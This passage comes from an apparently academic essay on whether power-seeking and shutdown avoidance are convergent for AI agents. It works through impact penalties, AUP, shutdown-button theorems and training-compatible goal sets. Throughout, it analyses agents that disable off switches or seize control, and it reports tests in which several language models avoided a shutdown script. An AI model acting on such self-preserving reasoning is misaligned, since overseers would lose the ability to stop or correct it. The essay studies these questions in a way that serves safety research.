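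The corresponding result for strict preference is well known in game theory. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best response to some mixed strategy of the opponent exactly when no mixed strategy is strictly better against everything the opponent might do. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* credits this result to a 1984 paper by Pearce. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) uses the minimax theorem to prove a version with weak dominance.

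*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with admissible probabilities in place of admissible utilities. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One gamble pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, a second pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays nothing for heads and 4 for tails. The first gamble is never the best choice, but neither of the others beats it across the whole range. The second is worse than the first when the probability of heads is below 0.35, and the third is worse when it is above about 0.41. Taking the second gamble with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.2 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, so this mixture is always better than the first gamble.

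If the set of admissible functions is not convex, L can win under every one of them without any such mixture. Suppose an agent told to keep the garden tidy can go to the shed, where it will have time to use the mower or the rake but not both, or can call a neighbour who does a fair job of mowing and raking. One admissible function values only the grass and the other only the leaves. Each gives 1 to the right tool, 0 to the wrong one and 0.8 to the neighbour's work. Going to the shed is better under both functions, though because of a different tool in each case, so "it goes to the shed" is supertrue. But any mixture of mowing and raking is worth at most 0.5 under one of the functions. If a function that weighs grass and leaves equally is also admissible, the prediction becomes indeterminate, because that function gives 0.5 to either tool and 0.8 to the neighbour's work.

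### Shutdown that stays available

The cleaning robot can switch off at its charger or roll into the hall, which leads to the kitchen and the study. Suppose its designers install a second switch in the hall that leads to the same off state. From the hall, the robot can then end up off or in either room, while switching off at the charger leaves it only the off state. If only the long-run average reward counts, the extra step through the hall does not affect the result. Rolling into the hall is therefore optimal under every reward function on states, including one that gives 1 to being off and 0 to everything else.

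Turner and colleagues' shutdown corollary covers only most reward functions. With the second switch, delay is optimal under every reward function, so "delay is optimal" is supertrue. "The robot delays" is not supertrue, because under the function that rewards being off, both switches give an average of 1 and the robot can use either. Shutdown is a single certain outcome, a corner of the space of lotteries, so it can't lie in the interior of any option set. More options can therefore never make delay strictly better under every non-constant function.

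The result also doesn't justify postponing shutdown forever. If the hall had a hundred switches in a row, passing any of the first ninety-nine would be optimal, but passing all hundred would give an average of 0 under the function that rewards only being off.

With discounting, the reward functions no longer all agree. Let γ = 0.9, let the hall have a reward of 0, and leave the first reward after the choice undiscounted. Under the function that rewards only being off, switching off at the charger is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while using the switch in the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The next table adds two other reward functions.

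| Reward for off, kitchen | Off at once | Hall, then off | Hall, then kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.95, 1 | 9.5 | 8.55 | 9 |
| 0.5, 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The convex-hull condition explains the first row. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward, so visits can replace probabilities in the theorem. Switching off at once puts all ten units of visits on the off state. Any plan that goes through the hall, or any mixture of such plans, puts one of the ten on the hall. Immediate shutdown therefore lies outside the convex hull of those plans, and some reward function must favour it. A patient robot loses proportionally less by waiting (with γ = 0.99 the values are 100 and 99), but there is still a difference whenever γ is below 1.

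Delay can still be at least as good under every admissible function if those functions satisfy a further condition. With γ = 0.9, each of them must have

reward for hall + 9 × (the higher of off and the best room) ≥ 10 × reward for off.

This holds, for example, if every admissible function values being in the hall at least as much as being off. Whether an instruction such as "keep the floors clean" implies this condition depends on what the instruction means, which can't be determined from the geometry.

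Tarsney argues more generally that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. If an agent is destroyed, only one lottery over outcomes remains. With some idealization, a surviving agent could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so the set of lotteries available to it includes that one, usually in its interior. The idealization matters because an idle agent still exists. If an admissible goal values the agent being switched off, the outcomes must specify whether it is off, and doing nothing no longer reproduces shutdown. Survival then includes the shutdown option only if the agent can switch itself off later and its goal is indifferent to when this happens.

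### Power at a price

Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority rarely hold in practice, because most actions rule out some outcome that others leave open. An agent that spends the afternoon buying a better mower may be able to keep the garden tidier all summer, but it can no longer have the garden tidy by this evening. If one admissible reading of the instruction is that the garden should be tidy by this evening, that reading favours using the old mower now. The admissible readings then don't all favour buying the new mower, even if it makes many more outcomes possible.

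Extra options can also make an agent worse off. Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse, but Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption for most of their analysis. They mention people who want to commit themselves for strategic reasons, expect to be tempted, or find a long menu harder to think about. An ideal expected-utility maximizer has no trouble with temptation or long menus, but it may well have reason to commit itself if others respond to what it is able to do.

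Tarsney points out that the drawbacks of pursuing power matter less to an agent that could gain near-absolute power, since few outcomes would then be out of its reach. They matter more in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything and pursuing power usually rules out a quiet, private life. Thorstad makes a stronger demand, that anyone who predicts catastrophe show that artificial agents would accept the disempowerment of humanity as a worthwhile tradeoff. Under the supervaluation test, this would have to hold for every admissible goal, including those that give the most weight to what humanity would lose.

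## Goals that penalize acquisition or change

An agent might pass up a new mower only because it has to tidy the garden by this evening. Other goals penalize power itself, or the changes that come with it. Researchers have designed several such goals as safety measures, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward for a task. Many of them are still not dissenting goals, under which the option with less power is strictly better. Whether a goal is dissenting depends on exactly what the penalty applies to.

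### What the penalty applies to

Suppose a gardening robot can take a master key that opens every shed and gate on an estate. Its goal could give it a reason to leave the key alone in any of these ways:

| The goal | What the reward depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| values shutdown itself | the state | +1 for each step spent off |
| disvalues holding resources or options | the state, if it records what the agent holds | −1 for each step with the key |
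| disvalues acquiring them | the state and the action | −5 for taking the key |
| disvalues change in the world | the current state and an earlier one | −1 for each thing that changes |
| disvalues change that the agent causes | the current state and a baseline | −1 for each thing that would have been different without the agent |

A goal of being shut down is an ordinary reward function on states, but it doesn't always favour switching off at once, because someone may undo the shutdown. Suppose the robot has 100 steps. If it switches off now, its owner will restart it after 20 steps and remove the switch. If it first spends 10 steps using the master key to lock itself in a shed and then switches off, it can stay off for the other 90. The robot does better by taking the key, even though it is rewarded only for being off.

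A penalty for holding the key is also a reward on states, as long as the state records who has the key. A penalty for taking the key depends on more than that, because a robot that took it and a robot that received it as a gift may end up in the same state. One has to attach this penalty to the action or extend the state to include the last action, an extension that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) mention in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. If the robot already has the key, a penalty of 1 per step for holding it gives the robot a reason to hand it back, while a penalty only for taking it lets the robot keep the key without further penalty.

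Penalizing a robot for gaining options is harder than penalizing it for acquiring objects, because whether an object adds options depends on the environment's transition function. The key adds options only if it fits some lock. For one fixed environment, a designer could count the states that the robot can reach from each position and subtract that number from the reward there. But if someone changed the locks, the numbers would be wrong. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call tasks that concern what an agent could do "modal". They find that a single numerical reward that depends only on the current step can't express most of these tasks.

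*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) nevertheless suggests penalizing an agent for having options, as measured by its empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has more empowerment if it has the key. Other researchers had mostly built agents that maximize empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses the measure to evaluate language-model agents without choosing goals for them in advance.

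A goal that penalizes change must compare the current state with something. If the comparison is with the starting state, the penalty is a fixed function of the current state. If each change is penalized once, when it happens, the penalty depends on two successive states. If only the changes the agent causes are penalized, the goal needs a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

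### A change-averse agent that takes control

Suppose a goal subtracts 1 from the reward for each feature of the world that changes, whatever the cause. Outside forces change one feature with probability 0.05 per step. The agent can stay passive, or it can immediately take full control, which changes three features but prevents any further change.

| What counts | Steps | Expected loss if passive | Loss if it takes control |
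|---|---|---|---|
| every change | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| every change | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| only changes the agent causes | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| only changes the agent causes | 100 | 0 | 3 |

If every change counts, the agent should take control whenever it has more than 60 steps ahead of it. If it has no deadline but discounts the future, its expected loss from staying passive is 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 when γ = 0.98 and 5 when γ = 0.99. Trying to take control incurs a loss of 3, so the agent does it only if it is patient enough. Over 100 steps, an attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 60% chance of working, because success would prevent a loss of 5.

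The threshold also depends on how the goal counts changes. If the penalty is 1 for every step that each feature stays changed, the three early changes add to the total throughout, so taking control is better only beyond 119 steps.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulation in which agents interfere for this reason. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone. But a penalty for losing options compared with the starting state led the agent to take the dish away, because eaten sushi can't be restored.

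If only the changes the agent causes count, passivity incurs no penalty over any number of steps, so the goal always favors passivity, contrary to the prediction. The penalty for control depends on whether preventing a change counts as causing one. If the penalty is the number of differences between the actual world and the world in which the agent did nothing, control incurs a penalty of about 8 over 100 steps, for the three features that the agent changed and the five that it stopped from changing. Passivity has the lower penalty whether or not prevented changes count.

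### Relative reachability

Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposed penalties in one form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how much the two states differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Three baselines are common. The simplest is the starting state. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would now be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

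For d, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can't get from x to y, and something in between if it can get there after a delay. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × the sum over y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where s is the current state, b is the baseline and |S| is the number of states. If an action makes 4 of 20 states unreachable and leaves the rest as easy to reach as before, the penalty is 0.2. A simpler penalty would ask only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But that penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one test, the agent had to move a box out of its way. The simpler penalty let it push the box into a corner, while relative reachability made it take a longer path that left the box movable.

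The "max" in the formula means that the penalty counts lost access to states but not gained access, so it gives the gardening robot no reason to leave the master key alone. It doesn't make the agent accept shutdown either. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch before it ended the episode. With the inaction baseline, the agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not when it also counted gains.

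### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, build the penalty on gains into their method, known as AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

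PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the task and SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose two auxiliary functions are each worth 10 to the gardening robot if it does nothing. Taking the master key would raise these values to 14 and 12, so the penalty is 6, or 0.3 after dividing by the scale of 20. Breaking the mower would lower both values to 7, so the penalty is also 0.3.

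The designer doesn't need to know which goal is the right one. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal once someone supplies it. They tested the idea in five gridworlds, usually with 30 random auxiliary functions, although five were enough to avoid side effects in one of them. The full method passed all five tests. Versions with a different baseline, or with a penalty for losses only, failed some of them:

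| Version of AUP | Off switch | Vase rescued from a conveyor belt | Pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| stepwise inaction baseline, gains and losses | leaves it on | keeps the vase safe | lets it pass |
| starting-state baseline | disables it | keeps the vase safe | blocks it |
| inaction baseline | leaves it on | puts the vase back to break | lets it pass |
| losses only | disables it | keeps the vase safe | lets it pass |

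The full method makes an agent averse to having more or less power than it would have after doing nothing. If inaction leads to shutdown, staying on counts as a gain in power, so the agent may let the shutdown happen. If inaction leaves the agent running, switching itself off would reduce its auxiliary values, typically to zero, and incur a penalty of λ. So an AUP goal can be a dissenting goal for the prediction "it resists shutdown" but not for "it doesn't switch itself off". Turner and colleagues intended both results.

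The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for each step the agent is switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable an off switch. With γ = 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although an agent that never disables the switch gets nothing. Turner and colleagues avoid this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice. A version without the simulation disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

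### Where the penalties fail

Doing nothing can be dangerous, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that such a driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparison with a baseline shows how much difference the agent makes, not how well things are going. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also draws this distinction.

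The rescued vase illustrates a failure called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its task to get closer to the baseline. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, even when offsetting would be useful. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door departs from the baseline and is penalized.

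One response is to allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent as long as its task remains complete, so that it has no reason to undo it. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it continues to earn reward after finishing. A fix to an impact penalty can therefore make an agent resist a shutdown it would otherwise have accepted.

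The weight λ is also hard to set. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually leads to a very different state, so a large λ makes the agent do nothing and a small one may permit real harm. A designer who lowers λ step by step could go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does real harm.

Some later work reduces these problems. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, except those it couldn't have done by default. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extends AUP beyond gridworlds and finds that a single random auxiliary function is enough to avoid many side effects.

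These methods remain a doubtful defence against power-seeking. In the 2022 dissertation that includes the work on AUP, Turner writes that none of its approaches reliably prevents power-seeking. On AXRP, Turner also expected competing firms to keep raising how much impact they allow. For language-model agents, researchers have mainly studied side effects by testing models, not by training them to avoid the effects, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

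### When a smaller menu is better

An agent can also prefer fewer options because of what it would do with the extra ones, or because having them is unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. This person wants a vegetarian meal but knows that a hamburger will be tempting by lunchtime, and so may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer say that someone has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer some menu to a larger one that contains it. This is the opposite of Kreps's preference for flexibility.

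In their model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

where u is the utility of an item when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the item with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one chosen.

Lecture notes from Columbia University give salad a u of 4 and a v of 0, fish 2 and 1, and a burger 1 and 4. The formula then gives these values:

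| Menu | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| salad | salad | 4 |
| salad, fish | salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| salad, burger | burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Adding fish makes the person worse off even though they still choose salad. Adding the burger makes them worse off and changes their choice. The model's main assumption, called Set Betweenness, is that if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this excludes some plausible cases, such as temptations that add up and make the combined menu worse than either menu alone.

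Even the strongest results about larger option sets fail for an agent that values commitment, because it can prefer a smaller set of options. The convex-hull theorem assumes that a set is worth as much as its best lottery, so adding options can never make the set worse. Treating "salad with a burger on the menu" and "salad with nothing else on the menu" as different outcomes would avoid the contradiction, but the larger menu would then no longer contain everything in the smaller one, so the theorem wouldn't apply to the comparison.

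A goal that gives an agent reason to limit a person's options may also give it reason to gain more control itself. If someone asks an agent to help them eat well, then on one reading of the request, the agent should keep burgers off the menu, and it may need more control to do that.

### Aversion, attraction and ignorance

Tarsney's convergence results assume that agents care only about final outcomes. Tarsney then considers agents that may also dislike power-seeking itself. If this dislike can be arbitrarily strong, an observer can't be certain that an agent will take any particular action, so no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. But an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. Tarsney therefore suggests that agents may still be more likely than not to choose power, but leaves the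 details for another paper.

The claim about absolute convergence is correct, but it doesn't require a strong aversion. The earlier agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and its alternative is an even lottery. Having the choice raises expected utility by 0.7 × (highest utility − average utility). If the utilities are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the gain is 0.007, so an aversion worth 0.01 outweighs it.

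To compare aversions across agents, set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0. In this example, the advantage of having the choice then ranges from 0.23, when the middle outcome is as good as the best, to 0.47, when it is as bad as the worst. Having the choice is therefore still better under every admissible goal if all the aversions are below 0.23, and under none if they are all above 0.47.

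Tarsney's other suggestion, about ignorance, also holds in a simple model. Suppose that an aversion to power of any given size is as likely as an attraction of the same size, and that these attitudes are independent of the agent's other preferences. In the two-room environment, suppose a reward function makes going left better by g. Exchanging the rewards of the two rooms then makes going right better by at least g. An agent with the original function needs an attraction greater than g to go right, while an agent with the exchanged function goes right unless its aversion is at least that large. Averaged over the two functions, the chance of going right is therefore at least half, so the bare majority still holds.

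Larger majorities shrink, however. In the Pac-Man example with utilities 10, 5 and 0, survival is better than death by 10 under two functions, better by 5 under two others, and worse by 5 under the remaining two. Adding an attitude to survival itself, drawn uniformly from −20 to 20 (negative numbers are aversions), reduces the two-thirds majority to 58%. If the range is −100 to 100, the majority falls to about 52%, because the attitude nearly always outweighs the original difference in utility.

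The symmetry assumption is also less secure for agents built for a purpose. Someone who writes instructions is more likely to add "don't take more access than you need" than "take as much access as you can". Training that rewards agents for winning games of conquest might have the opposite effect. Such instructions or training would be evidence about the agent's preferences, and Tarsney's suggestion applies only when there is no such evidence.

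None of these probabilities matter to the supervaluation test, where an admissible aversion and an equally strong attraction don't cancel out.

### How large a gain outweighs the penalty

"The robot takes the key" is not supertrue if leaving the key is at least as good under even one admissible goal that penalizes acquisition. If the penalty is smaller than what the robot would gain, taking the key is better under that goal, as it is under all the others.

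The result depends on whether the penalty recurs. Suppose the key lets the robot earn an extra 0.1 per step:

| Penalty | Net gain over 40 steps | Net gain over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for taking the key | 4 − 5 = −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 0.2 for each step with the key | 4 − 8 = −4 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

The benefit of having the key makes up for a one-time penalty of 5 after 50 steps. If the robot is instead penalized for every step it holds the key, the penalty grows as fast as the benefit, so more steps don't offset it. Even then, the robot might still take the key if it could use it once and throw it away.

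AUP with the stepwise baseline acts more like a one-time penalty. Once the robot has the key, doing nothing leaves it with the key, so keeping it adds no further penalty. Suppose that taking the key would double the value of every auxiliary function. With λ = 0.67, the weight in the main experiments, the penalty would be 0.67. With γ = 0.996, an extra reward of 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 2.5. Leaving aside any penalty for what the robot does with the key, even this small improvement justifies taking it.

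A λ above 2.5 would prevent that, but in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ.

In an experiment with language-model agents, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a milder form of the same tradeoff. The agents could do favours for one team that risked harming another, absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

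Designers can instead impose restraint as a constraint that no gain can outweigh. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies such a constraint to harm to others. Its agent first rules out unacceptable actions, then pursues its own objective among those that remain. The paper notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, whereas its constraint protects the people the agent affects.

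A penalty can have the same effect as a constraint if the possible gain is bounded. If the total reward for gardening always lies between 0 and 100, a single penalty of more than 100 for taking the key outweighs anything the robot could gain by taking it. Under a goal with that penalty, the robot does better to leave the key whenever it has the choice, so if the goal is admissible, "the robot takes the key" can't be supertrue.

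## Which goals count as admissible

A goal that penalizes taking the master key can block a prediction only if it is admissible. A theorist could exclude it by requiring goals to depend only on states, as Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems do. But a goal can also depend on everything an agent observes and does over time. The majority of goals that favour staying alive can be enormous when goals depend only on observations, and can disappear when they also depend on actions.

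### A grid of pixels

Turner shows this with a small example. An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. Suppose the image has four pixels and the agent makes five choices. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control until the end.

An observation history is the sequence of images that the agent sees. After pixel 1, only one sequence is possible. After pixel 2, the agent has four more choices among four pixels, which gives 4⁴ = 256 sequences. If a utility function over observation histories gives every sequence a different number, the count works as it did for Pac-Man's endings, and pixel 2 is a better start than pixel 1 under 256/257 of the functions in its orbit. Turner's episodes last 50 steps, so even a 10-by-10 image would give 100⁴⁹, or 10⁹⁸, sequences.

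The majority is smaller if goals depend only on the final image and whether the agent is alive. Turner counts sixteen final images for a living agent with four pixels. But every step flips exactly one pixel, so half of those images can't occur after a fixed number of steps. That leaves eight outcomes in which the agent is alive and one in which it is dead.

An action-observation history also records what the agent tries to do at each step. A dead agent can keep choosing pixels, and its four remaining choices produce 256 different records, all with the same image. Suppose we pair each record that starts with pixel 1 with a record that starts with pixel 2 and swap their utilities. This turns every function that favours one start into a function that favours the other, so neither start is favoured by a majority of these functions.

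| What utility depends on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Share of each orbit favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final image | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| all the images | 1 | 256 | 256/257 |
| all the images and actions | 256 | 256 | 1/2 |

If all the functions in any one row are admissible, "pixel 2 is the better start" is indeterminate, whatever the share. Widening the admissible set from functions over states to functions over histories can also remove existing agreement among the functions. For the cleaning robot with a second off switch in the hall, "delay is optimal" was supertrue when only the long-run average reward counted. But a utility function over histories can give 1 to switching off at the charger and 0 to every other history. If that function is admissible, the prediction becomes indeterminate.

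The line between states and histories depends partly on how one describes the environment. If a log of the robot's actions is part of the state, a function on states can reward any sequence of actions. Adding the log doesn't change what an agent does if its goal ignores the log, so instrumental convergence persists among such goals. Goals that favor power-seeking lose their majority only when one also counts the many new functions that depend on the log's contents. For this to happen, the log must also keep recording the agent's choices after the agent has lost all other influence, as the action records in the pixel example do. An ordinary security camera wouldn't, because a destroyed robot can't affect what the camera films.

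### Caring how something is done

Any behaviour can be optimal for some utility function over actions. For any policy, a function can give one point each time the agent does what the policy prescribes, which makes that policy the only optimal one. This works even for a robot that does nothing but twitch. Knowing that an agent maximizes some function of this kind therefore excludes no behaviour, which is a good reason to doubt that all such functions are goals. One would expect a goal to help predict what an agent does next, and a function constructed from its past actions doesn't.

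But people often care how something is done. A chess player may want to win without cheating, and a gardener may prefer to ask before borrowing a rake. These goals depend on actions, and excluding them for that reason would be strange.

The trouble comes more from the arbitrariness of the goals than from their dependence on actions. Suppose the agent in the pixel example wants never to choose the same pixel twice in a row. Of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records of its five choices, 4 × 3⁴ = 324 satisfy this rule. The orbit of the corresponding function contains every way of picking 324 records out of 1,024, which is about 10²⁷⁶ functions. Almost none of these can be described by a rule much shorter than a list of the chosen records. One can accept the original rule as a possible goal without accepting its permutations.

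An agent can also follow that rule whether or not it survives. A dead agent can still vary its choices, so pixels 1 and 2 are equally good starts. An ordinary goal about conduct can therefore stop a prediction of survival from being supertrue, even if the goal assigns no value to death.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

Goals about conduct matter most when a person asks an agent to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's setup, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed. Five are familiar principles of choice, and the sixth is that the agent is indifferent between histories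 that differ only in what it did about the button.

Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. It also becomes part of the history, so ignoring the request and honouring it lead to different histories even if everything that follows is the same. An agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between them. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something but drops it when told to.

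Suppose the gardening robot gives staying on a utility of 10 and being off 6. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.9, and if it interferes, with probability 0.1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and interfering is worth 9.6. So the robot interferes unless a request changes something:

- If its goal attaches a cost of more than 3.2 to interfering after a request, it leaves the button alone.
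- If the request raises its estimate of the chance that continuing will cause a disaster, and the disaster has a utility of −100, it would rather be off once that chance exceeds about 3.6%.

The change in belief matters under any goal that treats the disaster as bad enough, but ignoring a request is bad in itself only under a goal that depends on history. A theorist who admits only goals about final outcomes therefore excludes respect for requests, and might find that "the robot interferes" is supertrue only because of that exclusion.

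Thorstad accepts that one could assume agents care little about human preferences, but asks for a defence of that assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to make agents that always do what people want, and hard to train them not to tamper with buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of perfect obedience without being ready to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right, and if only some admissible goals give the request enough weight, neither "it interferes despite the request" nor "it complies" is supertrue.

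Some evidence suggests that the details of a request affect how language models behave. In tests that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When instructed to allow it, o3 still avoided it in 2% of cases, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Other researchers tested three models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained how to comply, or when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. These tests are weak evidence about dangerous situations, because newer systems have since overtaken all the models tested and nothing harmful depended on the shutdown.

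Some designers would like an agent's goal to leave survival unsettled. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A set of utility functions can represent this. Let u(h) be the value of what happens in history h, and admit every function of the form

u(h) + c(length of h),

where c can assign any number to each length. The functions agree about histories of the same length and disagree about all others. "It collects as many coins as it can in the time it has" is then supertrue, and "it prolongs its life" is indeterminate. In practice, the training rewards agents for randomizing between short and long histories.

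Thorstad objects that training agents to be neutral about how long a game lasts makes them less useful. In one small game, an agent has two steps but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both of the game's coins, while the neutral agent sometimes lets the game end early. The neutral agent would have been no more likely to press the button if the longer game had contained a hundred coins.

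### Goals that fit the training

An observer might narrow the set of goals by looking at how the agent behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar divide an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a function that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

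Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state, where one action leads to a terminal shutdown state and all the others lead elsewhere. The environment is finite, and they make these further assumptions:

- Training gives the agent a goal, which is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- No reward is negative.
- From the new state, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.
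- The agent is patient enough that it can expect more than one discounted visit to at least one recurrent state, meaning a state to which some policy is certain to return.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With γ = 0.9, a room that it can enter immediately and never leave is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the room's. Swapping the two rewards gives the room the larger one, which the agent then collects at every step, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Each recurrent state worth more than one visit allows another such swap, so with n of these states, the n-fold theorem gives a majority of at least n to 1 for staying on over shutdown.

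n increases with the agent's patience. With γ = 0.9, a room that takes k extra steps to reach is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ visits, which is more than one for every room up to 21 extra steps away. With γ = 0.5, only rooms that the agent can enter at once pass the test.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in the new situation. Their theorem is closer to real training because it draws goals only from the reward functions compatible with training, not from all reward functions. But this narrower set still contains goals that favor shutdown. We can construct one from any function in the set by changing the reward for shutdown to 1 and the reward for every other unvisited state to 0. The new function is still in the set because training does not constrain those rewards, and it makes shutdown uniquely best in the new state. "The agent avoids shutdown" is therefore indeterminate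 if the whole training-compatible set is admissible, however large n is.

Both this argument and the paper's proof assume that the training behaviour stays optimal when the rewards of unvisited states change. This holds if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. But if the agent could have opened a door and never did, a large enough reward behind it would make leaving it shut suboptimal, and the changed reward function would no longer fit the training behaviour.

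The assumption that the agent can't return to any training state also excludes the evidence most likely to make the compatible reward functions agree. Suppose that in training the cleaning robot was always one step from both the kitchen and switching itself off, and always chose the kitchen. Every compatible function must make the kitchen at least as good as being off. If the robot later faces the same two options from an unfamiliar garage, staying on is at least as good as shutting down under every compatible function. If it had always switched itself off in training, shutting down would be at least as good under all of them.

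*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as replacing an idealization about optimality with one about training-compatibility. Thorstad objects to the random draw, which makes every compatible function equally likely. If you found someone's albino snake unattended, you could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. If experience placed no limits on how you value new situations, each extra option would make you less likely to walk away. But you have learned that stealing is wrong, and that applies to a snake of a colour you have never seen. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

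This objection about probability also applies to admissibility. If an agent values states through general features, a function that penalises the theft of every snake except albino ones doesn't acceptably specify its goal. Excluding such functions could shrink the admissible set a great deal. The remaining functions still might not agree, since the coin and the end of the level are both general features. The exclusion also wouldn't favour survival in particular, because, as Thorstad suggests, an agent might also learn a general rule that it should honour shutdown requests.

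### What training selects

One can ask which goals training makes more common instead of assuming that goals are drawn at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* gave an early argument that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize misbehaviour, so it would earn high reward, which would strengthen those goals.

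Recent work tries to measure this kind of selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait, to language models. In its simplest form,

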